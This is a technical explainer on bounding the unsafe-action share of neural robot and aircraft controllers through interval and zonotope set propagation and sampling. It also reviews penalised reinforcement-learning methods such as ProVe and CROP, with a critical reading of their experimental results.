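# Estimating how likely a learned controller is to act unsafely by propagating sets of states, and training against that estimate

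## What is being estimated, and how a set of states passes through a network

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It takes in the system's state, such as the distances from a robot's laser scanner or the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs an action, such as a turn or a motor torque. Engineers also call it a policy, especially when it is trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights through trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A controller can earn a high reward and still choose a dangerous action in states that nobody tested.

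Set propagation checks a whole region of states without trying each one. It passes the region through the network and returns a region that contains every possible output. If the output region contains no dangerous actions, the controller is safe for every state in the original region. If it does contain some, further computation can measure how much of the original region leads to dangerous actions, and that measurement can serve as an estimate of how likely the controller is to act unsafely. Researchers have applied set propagation to wheeled robots, aircraft collision avoidance, quadrotors and controllers that steer by camera. Several have also included the estimate in the training objective so that the controller learns to reduce it.

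### The loop, and why test runs miss things

Write x for the state and π for the controller. One time step of the system is

x' = f(x, π(x)),

where the function f, the dynamics, gives the next state x' from the current state and the chosen action. Then x' goes back into the controller, and so on round the loop. This makes a controller different from an image classifier, whose answer to one picture has no influence on which picture comes next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that a policy shapes the distribution of states it meets, and that errors too small to matter in any one step can add up to a failure over a long run.

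The obvious way to find out whether the loop is safe is to run it many times. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. A controller that fails once in 10,000 runs therefore has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 test runs without a failure. At 95% confidence, n runs without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above roughly 3/n. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to cars. New York's taxis had about one crash with death or serious injury per 134 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes around 400 million miles without such a crash, which the entire taxi fleet would take about five months to drive. This figure assumes that the test miles resemble real driving.

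Test runs also mostly cover the states that the controller usually visits. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the states that a controller visited over 10,000 episodes of CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. The states in which it broke a safety rule were in regions it seldom entered. Ordinary testing would probably have missed them, but an unusual starting position might be enough to reach them.

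Falsification means searching for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability that a failure occurs. Finding a failure is very useful to whoever has to fix the controller, but failures may still exist if the search finds none.

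### Share, probability of an unsafe action, probability of failure

"How likely is this controller to act unsafely?" has at least three reasonable readings, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

All of these methods need a statement of what counts as unsafe. For single decisions, this is a safety property, a rule of the form "for states in this region, the controller must not choose this action". Corsi and colleagues give the example of a small robot with four distance readings, scaled so that 1 means at least a metre of free space. If the reading on the right is at most 0.07 and the other three are above 0.07, the network's score for turning right must be lower than its score for turning left.

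The unsafe share, which Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate, is the fraction of the region's volume on which the controller breaks the property. It depends only on the network and the region, not on the dynamics, so a state that never occurs counts as much as one that occurs often.

The probability of an unsafe action is the chance that the controller breaks the property in a state drawn from a given probability distribution. It weights states by that distribution instead of by volume, so it equals the unsafe share when the distribution is uniform. Like the unsafe share, it concerns a single decision. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) treats the problem of finding such probabilities for neural networks in general.

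The failure probability is the probability that a run of the system enters a failure state, such as a collision or a fallen pole, within a stated number of steps, called the horizon. It depends on the starting states, the controller and the dynamics f.

These quantities can differ widely, as a toy example shows. A robot drives down a corridor, and x is its position between 0 and 1. The controller moves it forward by 0.01 per step, except when 0.50 ≤ x < 0.51, where it swerves into the wall. The robot's starting position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The unsafe share of the corridor is 1%, but the probability of an unsafe action under the starting distribution is 0. The failure probability is 0 over 30 steps and 100% over 60, because every run reaches the unsafe strip after 40 to 50 steps. Conversely, a controller that acts unsafely on 90% of the corridor never fails if the robot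 starts in the other 10% and stays there.

Corsi and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. This is false in the corridor, where the actual probability is a hundred times the violation rate. The CartPole plot supports the claim for one controller, whose unsafe states happen to be rare, but the definition of the violation rate does not guarantee it in general.

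Their experiment on aircraft collision avoidance supports a weaker but still useful conclusion, that the unsafe share ranked the networks correctly by risk, though its size was a poor guide to the size of the risk. They took six networks that advise a pilot which way to turn and measured the unsafe share for two rules, never to turn left towards a close intruder on the left and never to turn right towards one on the right. All six networks had earned the maximum reward, so the reward could not be used to tell them apart. As the unsafe share fell from about 50% to about 5%, the estimated collision rate fell at every step, from 14.21% to 0.72%. They estimated this rate by comparing the networks' choices with the correct actions in a data set of dangerous situations, so it is closer to the probability of an unsafe action, under a different distribution of states, than to the probability of a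 failure over a flight.

### The interval rules

The simplest region to pass through a network is a box, which gives each variable one interval. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the rules for each layer. Each rule must be sound, which means that for every input in the box, the true output lies inside the computed interval. A sound rule can still produce an interval that is wider than necessary.

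A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and adds a constant b. For one output with weights w_i and inputs between l_i and u_i, the smallest possible value takes the lower end of each input that has a positive weight and the upper end of each input that has a negative one:

lower end = b + Σ (w_i ≥ 0) w_i·l_i + Σ (w_i < 0) w_i·u_i

Swapping l and u gives the upper end. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) writes the same rule with a centre μ and radius r for each interval. The new centres are Wμ + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed.

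The most common activation function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero. It never decreases as z grows, so applying it to both ends of [l, u] gives the new interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same rule works for tanh and the sigmoid. Because each step is sound, the whole sequence is sound, and carrying a box from the network's input to its output takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

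Many controllers compute a score for each available action and take the action with the highest. For these controllers, the check compares the intervals of the scores. If the upper end for "turn right" lies below the lower end for "turn left", the controller never turns right anywhere in the box. If the lower end for "turn right" lies above the upper ends of all the other scores, it turns right everywhere in the box. If the intervals overlap so that neither condition holds, the check can't determine whether the controller turns right everywhere, somewhere or nowhere in the box.

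### A worked example

Take a controller with one input and one output,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1,

and let y > 0.4 be unsafe. The function is simple enough to solve by hand. Up to x = 0.5 the second term is zero and y = x. From there on y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So the controller is unsafe exactly when x > 0.4, and the true unsafe share is 60%.

Applying the interval rules to the whole region puts the first term in [0, 1]. The input of the second ReLU lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the second term lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting gives y in [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1]. That range contains both safe and unsafe values, so the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

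The remedy is splitting. Cut the region into four equal cells and repeat:

- On [0, 0.25], y lies in [0, 0.25], and the whole cell is safe.
- On [0.25, 0.5], y lies in [0.25, 0.5], which is undecided.
- On [0.5, 0.75] the first term lies in [0.5, 0.75] and the second in [0, 0.25], so y lies in [0.25, 0.75]. Undecided.
- On [0.75, 1] the terms lie in [0.75, 1] and [0.25, 0.5], and y again lies in [0.25, 0.75].

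One quarter of the region is certainly safe and no part of it is certainly unsafe, so the unsafe share lies between 0 and 75%. With eight cells, the three lowest are safe and the other five are undecided, which narrows the range to 0 to 62.5%. With sixteen cells, six are safe, nine are unsafe, and one is undecided, so the unsafe share lies between 56.25% and 62.5%. The undecided cell runs from 0.375 to 0.4375 and contains the true boundary.

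Using equal cells wastes work by cutting cells that are already settled. Branch and bound cuts only the undecided ones. Here it needs ten new cells to reach the last of these results, and after that, two new cells per round are enough to halve the remaining gap.

Boetius and colleagues use this scheme for any distribution under which the probability of a box can be computed. The total probability of the boxes proved unsafe is the lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability of the boxes proved safe is the upper bound. The undecided boxes with the most probability are split next. If small values of x are more common than large ones in the example, with density 2(1 − x), the propagation through the network and the verdicts on the sixteen cells stay the same. Only the weighting of the boxes changes, which moves the bounds to 31.6% and 39.1%, around a true value of 36%.

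### Where the looseness comes from, and what reduces it

The lower bound in the example is still zero with eight cells but rises to 56.25% with sixteen. For x above 0.5, the true output is always 0.5 because the x in the first term cancels the x in the second. The interval rules bound the two terms separately and then subtract, as if x could be at the top of the cell in one term and at the bottom in the other. On a cell of width w, this gives the interval [0.5 − w, 0.5 + w]. Its lower end is above 0.4 only when w is below 0.1, which is true with sixteen cells but not with eight.

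The looseness of a sound bound is the gap between it and the true extreme value. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) characterizes this gap exactly for networks made only of linear layers. The tightest possible box comes from multiplying all the weight matrices together and then taking the absolute value of each entry. Propagating the box layer by layer takes the absolute values before multiplying, so positive and negative terms can no longer cancel.

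Zonotopes keep some of the cancellation. A zonotope describes each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Two variables that depend on the same ε move together. In the example x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, and the first ReLU leaves it alone because x is never negative. The second ReLU has an input of 0.5ε₁, which changes sign. For such an input with range [l, u], the rule in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* multiplies it by λ = u/(u − l), adds η = u(1 − λ)/2, and adds a fresh noise term of size η to cover the error. Here λ = 0.5 and η = 0.125, so the second term becomes 0.125 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.125ε₂. Subtracting it from the first leaves

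y = 0.375 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.125ε₂,

which lies in [0, 0.75], half the width of the interval result. After a single cut at 0.5 the cancellation is complete on the right-hand half, and the zonotope for y there is the single point 0.5.

| Equal cells | Unsafe share, intervals | Unsafe share, zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 2 | 0–100% | 50–100% |
| 4 | 0–75% | 50–75% |
| 8 | 0–62.5% | 50–62.5% |
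| 16 | 56.25–62.5% | 56.25–62.5% |

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines, one above and one below, valid for the range of inputs at that neuron. It then substitutes these lines from the last layer back to the first, using the upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight in front. This gives one linear function of the network's input that lies above the output and another that lies below it, and a short formula gives the extreme values of a linear function on a box. The two lines at a neuron may have different slopes. In the example, the second ReLU can be bounded from below by its own input, x − 0.5, and from above by 0.5x. The output then lies between 0.5x and 0.5, so y is in [0, 0.5], which in this case is the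 exact range. With equal slopes, the result would have been [0, 0.75], the same as for the zonotope.

Even the exact range leaves the region undecided, because the region contains both safe and unsafe states. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cuts needed, but regions that cross the boundary between safe and unsafe states must still be cut.

To assess failure over a horizon, the box must pass through the dynamics as well as the network. Applying f to the box of states and the bounds on the action gives a region that contains every possible next state. Repeating this gives an over-approximation of the reachable set, the set of all states the system can be in after a given number of steps. If none of these regions contains a failure state, no run from the starting region can fail within the horizon. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues,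 2026) describes how early tools chained box bounds in this way and ran into rapidly compounding errors, because the looseness of each step carries into the next.

### Sound bounds, samples and confidence

Any of the three quantities can come with one of three kinds of evidence behind it, and it pays to ask which.

A sound bound always holds, so the unsafe share in the example is certain to lie between 56.25% and 62.5%. For a failure probability, the bound is guaranteed only relative to the model, so a bound computed with the wrong f can be wrong for the real robot.

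A sampled estimate comes from drawing states at random and counting how many are unsafe. A thousand draws in the example would typically give a figure within a percentage point or two of 60%. Sampling takes little compute, works on networks of any size and, unlike an interval bound, doesn't tend to overestimate. But it gives little information about rare events. If the unsafe share were 0.01%, a thousand draws would contain no unsafe state about nine times out of ten, and the estimate would then be zero.

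A statistical confidence bound adds a margin of error to the count. If 600 of 1,000 independent draws are unsafe, Hoeffding's inequality puts the unsafe share between 55.7% and 64.3% with 95% confidence. This means the procedure produces an interval that misses the true share at most one time in twenty. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound" and, for high-risk uses, argue for bounds that are certain to hold. Statistical bounds are useful in practice because computing the share exactly is intractable in the worst case. This matters more in training, which may need thousands of fresh estimates, than in a single check before deployment.

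### From estimate to penalty

Let θ be the weights of the controller, J(θ) the reward it can expect, and D(θ) an estimate of how dangerous it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the θ with the largest J(θ). Penalised training looks for the largest value of

J(θ) − λ·D(θ).

The term λ·D(θ) is the penalty, and λ ≥ 0 is its weight (unrelated to the slope in the zonotope rule). If D is the unsafe share and λ = 10, lowering the share by ten percentage points is worth one unit of reward. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training. A very large λ can produce a controller that does nothing, because a robot that stands still breaks few rules. Even without a penalty, Corsi and colleagues found surprisingly low unsafe shares early in training, which they attributed to agents that had not yet learned the task and stayed in place or circled the same spot.

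The idea of training against a propagated bound comes from image classification, where Gowal and colleagues, among others, minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary error and a bound on the worst error under small changes to the image. For controllers, the penalised quantity D can be a share, a probability or the size of a reachable set, and it can come from a sound bound or from samples. Whether training can use the gradient of D depends on how D is computed. A penalty discourages unsafe behaviour but does not rule it out, so the finished controller may still have a D above zero, and a separate check after training is needed to find out how far above.

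## A navigation robot penalised for the unsafe share of nearby states

Between 2021 and 2025, a group of researchers centred on the University of Verona took the unsafe share, which a verifier computes after training, and used it as a penalty during training. Their main test case is the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map, using a few laser distance readings and the target's relative position. Set propagation took minutes per estimate, so the researchers estimated the share from random points during training and used set propagation only to check the finished controllers.

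### ProVe: proved, violated and undecided boxes

The verifier is ProVe, which Corsi and colleagues built for controllers that score every action and take the one with the highest score. Earlier verifiers mostly checked whether a single output stays inside a fixed interval. That suits a speed limit on a motor, but a rule about which way to turn depends on how two scores compare:

for every x in the region, y_right(x) < y_left(x).

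Even the exact range of each score may not settle such a rule. Suppose that across some region the score for left rises steadily from 1 to 3 while the score for right rises from 0 to 2. Left always wins by 1, yet the ranges [1, 3] and [0, 2] overlap. Cut the region into four equal cells and the ranges on the first cell are [1, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], which no longer overlap. The same happens on the other three cells. Splitting is therefore necessary here even with perfect bounds, and ProVe does a great deal of it:

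1. Start with the whole region as one box, stored as a row of numbers that holds the lower and upper end of each input.
2. Halve every box along one input. One matrix multiplication does this for all boxes together.
3. Pass each box through the network with the interval rules.
4. Compare the two score intervals. If they do not overlap, the rule is either proved or violated on the whole box. If they do, the box is undecided.
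5. Add the volume of the violated boxes to a running total, set the proved and violated boxes aside, and go back to step 2 with the undecided ones.

The violation rate, or unsafe share, is the running total divided by the volume of the region. ProVe also returns the violated boxes, which a robot could in principle search before each move.

Corsi and colleagues chose the plain interval rules because tighter methods, though they need fewer cuts, are harder to run in parallel. ProVe processes each box independently, so a graphics processor can handle huge numbers of them at once.

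ProVe would never finish splitting the boxes that straddle the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so the user sets a precision limit ε, below which it stops. For the TurtleBot3, the researchers set ε to the precision of the laser sensor, since the robot cannot detect smaller differences. For a robot arm, they used the smallest rotation of a joint. A finer limit can require far more computation, because in the worst case the number of boxes doubles with every round.

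On ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system often used to compare verifiers, ProVe checked the fifteen standard properties in 1,163 seconds. Neurify, an established verifier with tighter bounds, took about 25,500 seconds. That makes ProVe about 22 times faster overall, but only about 7.5 times faster without the one property that accounts for three quarters of Neurify's time. ProVe was slower than Neurify on four of the fifteen properties, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to the time spent loading data onto the graphics processor.

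They also compared two ways of specifying safety for these aircraft networks. A network that obeyed all fifteen standard properties had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%. They judged other networks only by the two rules about turning towards an intruder. The best of these had an unsafe share of about 5% and an estimated collision rate of 0.72%. So the two simple rules were nearly as informative as the fifteen detailed properties, even though the best network judged by them sometimes broke them.

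The other two tasks are robotic. The TurtleBot3 controller had twelve inputs: eleven laser readings spread over the half-circle in front of the robot, and the direction of the target. Its three actions were to turn left, go straight or turn right, all at constant forward speed. The rules were to go straight when the target was ahead and nothing was in the way, and never to turn towards a close obstacle on either side. For the Panda, an industrial arm, the network took in six joint angles and the target's three coordinates, and had one output for each direction of each joint. The rules forbade a joint at the end of its range from rotating any further, wherever the target and the other joints were.

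Corsi and colleagues tracked the unsafe share throughout training on both tasks. Once the agents began to learn, safety improved along with the success rate. Safety then became unstable, and networks with the same success rate had very different unsafe shares. Towards the end, safety got worse overall because the agents found shorter, riskier paths that earned more reward. An engineer who picks the final network by its reward may therefore pick a fairly dangerous one, which is a good reason to measure the unsafe share and to include it in the training objective.

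### When the rate overestimates failure

The corridor in the previous section contradicts Corsi and colleagues' claim that the violation rate overestimates the probability of failure, but for a single decision one can say exactly when the claim holds. Let q(x) be how often the controller meets state x, relative to how often it would meet it if it visited all states in the region equally. The average of q over the region is 1. Then

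probability of an unsafe action = violation rate × average of q over the violating states.

The violation rate overestimates how often the controller acts unsafely if the controller visits the violating states less often than average. There is some reason to expect this after training, because an agent gets the most practice in the states it visits most, and the CartPole plot is consistent with it. But it isn't guaranteed. If the violation rate is 2% and the controller visits the violating states twenty times as often as average, 40% of its decisions in the region are unsafe.

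The rate of unsafe actions can also differ from the rate of failures. Marzari and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that checking one decision at a time leaves out the future dynamics. A robot may recover from one bad turn, or crash after a series of turns that each obey the rules.

### Choosing among mutated networks

In *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022) used the unsafe share during training, though not yet as a penalty. Their method, Safety-Oriented Search, runs alongside PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and stores states in which the agent did something unsafe. At regular intervals it copies the network several times and adds random noise to the weights of each copy. It divides the noise on each weight by how sensitive the network's outputs are to that weight in the stored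 states, so the copies try somewhat different actions near those states without losing what the agent has learned.

Each copy then runs for several episodes. The method keeps the copies that earn at least as much reward as the current network with no more unsafe events. From these and the current network, it selects the one with the smallest unsafe share and continues training from there.

Formal verification was too slow even for these occasional comparisons. With the verifier Neurify, a training run of a couple of hours would have taken more than 48 hours. The researchers therefore ran sample states through the network and used the smallest and largest values of each output as its range. This made each check more than 73.8 times faster, and with 60 samples the estimated unsafe share differed from the formally verified one by less than 0.5%.

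Estimating the range from sampled points also reversed the direction of the error. Interval propagation gives a range that is too wide, which leaves some boxes undecided. Sampling gives a range that is too narrow, because the true extreme usually lies between the sampled points. Two ranges that are too narrow can look separate when the true ranges overlap, so the check may declare a box safe when part of it is unsafe.

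The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. Three rules about hazards ahead, to the right and to the left covered 98.7% of the unsafe states the agents visited. Safety-Oriented Search earned about as much reward as plain PPO, and its cost was close to that of Lagrangian PPO. Lagrangian PPO automatically adjusts the weight of a penalty to keep total cost under a limit, but it often achieved its low cost by standing still or driving in circles.

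It is harder to say how much of this came from measuring the unsafe share. In one task the researchers removed that step and chose the copy with the lowest cost instead. The method still beat the constrained alternatives, although it found safer networks earlier when the step was included. For Doggo, a four-legged robot, they had to leave the step out because they could not write sensible rules without knowing how its joints move.

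### Subtracting the share from the reward

A common way to teach a robot to avoid obstacles is to charge it a fixed cost for every collision. The cost is 1 in the state where the robot hits something and 0 a centimetre away, so the robot has to crash many times before it learns where the danger begins. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, replaced this cost with the unsafe share of the surrounding region. The training objective becomes the expected value of

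Σ γ^t · r_t − Z,

where r_t is the reward at step t, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and Z is the share. If the controller would drive forward in 80% of the states near an obstacle, it receives a larger penalty than one that would do so in 20% of them. Computing Z takes no extra driving, since it only requires running the network on more inputs.

The rule for an obstacle ahead shows what such a region looks like. The controller has eleven laser readings x₀ to x₁₀, and two inputs x₁₁ and x₁₂ for the distance and direction of the goal. The rule is:

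if x₅ is in [0, 0.05], the other ten laser readings are in [0, 1], and x₁₁ and x₁₂ are in [−1, 1], then the action must not be 4 (drive forward).

Only the middle reading, x₅, has a narrow range. Its limit of 0.05 is the smallest scaled distance at which the robot can still turn away at full speed. The ranges for the goal are wide, so the rule applies wherever the robot is heading. Similar rules forbid turning left or right towards a close obstacle.

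To compute the penalty in the current state, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Find all the rules whose region contains the current state.
2. Draw m random states from the region of each of these rules.
3. Run the network on every drawn state and subtract the score of the forbidden action from all the scores.
4. Count the states in which no difference is above zero. In these, the forbidden action has the highest score and the controller would choose it.
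5. Divide the count by the total number of states drawn.

For instance, if the scores are 3, 1 and 2 and the first action is forbidden, the differences are 0, −2 and −1, so the state counts as a violation.

These steps use sampling, without bound propagation, to estimate the quantity that ProVe bounds. The learning algorithm treats this estimate as part of the reward because a count of this kind has no useful gradient.

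Hand-written rules miss some unsafe states, so the method also generates a rule whenever the robot collides. It draws a box of fixed size around the collision state and forbids the action that led to the collision. In the fixed-obstacle task, an average of fewer than one hand-written rule applied to each unsafe state, so some collisions fell outside all of them. The generated rule covers these collisions but forbids only one action, even where two or three would lead to a crash.

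The obstacle rule also illustrates the problem with visited states, because most of its region consists of laser readings that no real room would produce. If the beams are 18 degrees apart, as on the robot in the ProVe experiments, and the robot squarely faces a flat wall, the two beams beside the middle one give readings only about 5% higher than the middle reading. Uniform sampling draws each of these two readings independently between 0 and 1, so both are below 0.1 in 1% of draws. A controller that drove forward only in that 1% would have an unsafe share of 1% but could still hit every flat wall it faced.

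### How close the samples came to ProVe

To test the estimate, Marchesini and colleagues took ten networks from random points in training and measured the unsafe share for the three rules. ProVe gave a mean of 76.53% in about 157 seconds. Using 100 random states gave a mean of 76.00% in about 0.053 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. Using 10,000 states gave 76.17% in 0.060 seconds.

During training the robot receives single estimates, which are noisier than these averages. If the true share is 76%, one estimate from 100 states has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The averages barely change between 1,000 and 10,000 states (76.13% and 76.17%), so the remaining gap to ProVe is probably a small systematic difference between the two methods. ProVe's precision limit is one possible cause.

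A more serious limitation is that all of these networks broke the rules in most of the region, and a small sample is much less reliable when errors are rare. If 0.1% of a region is unsafe, 100 random states will all miss the unsafe part about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), and the controller will receive no penalty. In the remaining cases the estimate is usually 1%, which is ten times too high, although the average over many estimates is correct. A thousand states would miss the unsafe part 37% of the time, and 10,000 almost never would. According to the researchers' timings, going from 100 states to 10,000 adds 0.007 seconds, so there is little reason to use the small sample.

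Even a larger sample will usually miss a small enough unsafe share, however. If one state in a million is unsafe, a sample of 10,000 will contain no unsafe states 99% of the time. An exact calculation would not help training much either, because the penalty shrinks with the unsafe share. With a weight of 1, an unsafe share of 0.1% lowers the robot's reward by 0.001, while reaching the goal adds 1. Exactness is more useful in the check after training, when someone has to decide whether the remaining unsafe states are acceptable.

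### What the penalty changed

The robot trained in simulated rooms, four metres by four metres, with either fixed or moving obstacles. In the versions the researchers analysed most closely, the robot could drive through obstacles. Each pass counted as a collision but did not end the episode, which gave the robot an incentive to take unsafe shortcuts. The researchers compared four algorithms over ten training runs each: plain PPO, PPO with a fixed penalty for each collision, PPO with the unsafe share as a penalty, and Lagrangian PPO.

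After training they measured the unsafe shares formally. The entries below are fractions of each rule's region, with their spreads.

| Obstacles and rule | Share penalty | Collision penalty | Lagrangian PPO | Plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ahead | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.27 ± 0.15 | 0.19 ± 0.00 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Fixed, left | 0.46 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.43 ± 0.35 | 0.49 ± 0.12 |
| Fixed, right | 0.42 ± 0.14 | 0.44 ± 0.33 | 0.55 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.16 |
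| Moving, ahead | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.23 | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.00 |
| Moving, left | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.36 ± 0.00 |
| Moving, right | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.08 ± 0.08 | 0.18 ± 0.16 | 0.40 ± 0.00 |

Marchesini and colleagues conclude that the share penalty is the safest overall. Its total over the three rules is the lowest in both environments, but the evidence for this ranking is thin. With fixed obstacles, the spreads of the share penalty and the collision penalty overlap on every rule. On the left rule, the difference of 0.04 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.05 for ten runs each. With moving obstacles, both penalties clearly beat plain PPO on the left and right rules, but the table does not show that either penalty is better than the other. Even after training against the share, the controller trained with the share penalty would still drive towards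 a close obstacle in nearly a quarter of the region with fixed obstacles, although many of those states may never occur.

A test in a room the robots had not seen before gives the share penalty better support. The room was six metres by six and contained fixed and moving obstacles of different shapes.

| Algorithm | Goals reached | Cost (collisions) | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 63.7 ± 11.3 |
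| Collision penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 29.2 ± 9.5 |
| Share penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 18.8 ± 1.7 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 19.5 ± 0.9 |

Plain PPO reached the most goals but collided about 5.2 times per goal. The collision penalty lowered this rate to 4.0, and the share penalty lowered it to 2.3. Lagrangian PPO collided about as often as the robot trained with the share penalty but reached only a third as many goals, so its rate was 7.3. Compared with plain PPO, the robot trained with the share penalty reached about a quarter fewer goals and had about two thirds fewer collisions.

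Two further experiments help show how much the rules matter. When the researchers replaced the wide ranges for the goal's position with a small box of constant size around the current state, performance dropped but remained better than with the collision penalty. Rules for a simulated drone were hard to write by hand, so the researchers used only those generated after unsafe events. The share penalty again had the best balance of reward and cost among the methods they tried.

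### Collecting rules from collisions

Hand-written rules require someone to know in advance how the robot can get into trouble. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) presents CROP, a method that lets the robot collect its own rules. After each collision, CROP takes the previous state, in which the robot chose the action that caused the collision. It turns each input x_i of that state into the interval [x_i − ε, x_i] and forbids the action anywhere in the resulting box. Here ε is the width of the box, not ProVe's precision limit. The interval extends only downwards to leave out readings that may be impossible.

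Many collisions resemble one another, so CROP merges similar rules. It treats two rules for the same action as different if, for at least one input, one of the two intervals lies in a danger zone such as [0, 0.09] and the gap between the intervals exceeds 0.1. For example, if the first laser reading was in [0.95, 1] in one collision and in [0.04, 0.09] in another, the rules stay separate because the second interval lies in the danger zone and the gap is 0.86. CROP replaces two similar rules with the smallest box that contains both.

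Merging in this way can make a region much larger than the evidence supports. The robot in these experiments had 21 laser readings and two inputs for the goal. If two boxes of equal size sit side by side along all 23 inputs, the merged box has 2²³ times the volume of either one, and the two original boxes together fill about one four-millionth of it. Random states from the merged box would almost never come from the surroundings of either collision. The unsafe share would instead measure how the controller behaves in situations between the two collisions, some of which may be safe.

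CROP empties its store of rules at the start of every episode to keep the store small, and it computes the penalty only after a collision. The robot therefore still has to crash to get safety information, as it does with the fixed cost, but each crash now gives it the estimated unsafe share of nearby states instead of a cost of 1.

The researchers trained controllers with this penalty, using 10,000 random states per estimate, and then formally measured the unsafe share on five hand-written rules. With fixed obstacles, the average unsafe share over the rules was 0.35 for CROP, 0.38 for the penalty with hand-written rules, 0.44 for Lagrangian PPO and 0.52 for the collision penalty. The order was the same with moving obstacles. The table's caption calls these numbers percentages, but they are probably fractions, because they are about as large as the fractions in the earlier experiment. CROP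 had only a small advantage over the penalty with hand-written rules, which did slightly better on the rules about turning left and right. The typical spread for a single rule was 0.1 to 0.2.

In an unfamiliar room, however, the costs differed greatly. CROP reached 8.8 goals at a cost of 1.8 ± 0.9, the collision penalty 8.4 goals at a cost of 2.4 ± 0.5, and the penalty with hand-written rules 8.2 goals at a cost of 84.9 ± 28.6. In the earlier experiment, a penalty with hand-written rules had clearly beaten the collision penalty in a new room, but here the robot trained with it collided 35 times as often. Marzari and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The later robot, unlike the earlier one, could see in every direction, and some of the rules were different. A penalty based on a few hand-written rules can apparently leave a robot very unsafe in surroundings that nobody tuned the rules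 for.

### The 2025 version and its guarantee

*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) combines the collected rules with the sampled penalty and adds a probabilistic guarantee. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, sets out the derivation and experiments under the 2025 paper's title.

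The guarantee answers the question of how many random states are enough. To estimate the unsafe share to within ±t with confidence 1 − δ, the thesis uses a Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent yes-or-no outcomes, and arrives at

m ≥ (3/t²) · ln(2/δ).

For a tolerance of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, this comes to about 6,360 states. That is more than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality, from the previous section, has 1/2 in place of the 3 and needs only about 1,060 states for the same guarantee. At 99% confidence, the thesis's formula guarantees only ±40 percentage points with 100 states and ±4 with 10,000.

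A tolerance of several percentage points is of little use for rare errors, since an estimate of zero would be compatible with a true share of 3%. Marzari concedes that the method is inefficient when the true share is very small and attributes this to the difficulty of the problem, since exact counting is intractable too. If none of 10,000 random states is unsafe, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound, putting the share below 0.046% with 99% confidence. Both bounds apply only to one region and to the network as it is at one moment. Training keeps changing the network and requires so many estimates that, at 99% confidence, some may well miss the tolerance.

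*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the sampling idea to controllers with memory, whose actions depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. It gives probabilistic estimates of the unsafe share within milliseconds. For a navigation task, the estimated share was about 1% on a four-by-four grid and about 13% on an eight-by-eight grid.

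The penalty also conflicts with the Markov property, the assumption normally made in reinforcement learning that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The unsafe share depends on the network's weights as well, so the same action in the same state can receive a different reward later in training. To address this in the thesis, Marzari gave the controller two more inputs, its own action probabilities from the previous step and the current training step. These inputs slowed learning and worsened the results within the available training time, so the main experiments did not use them.

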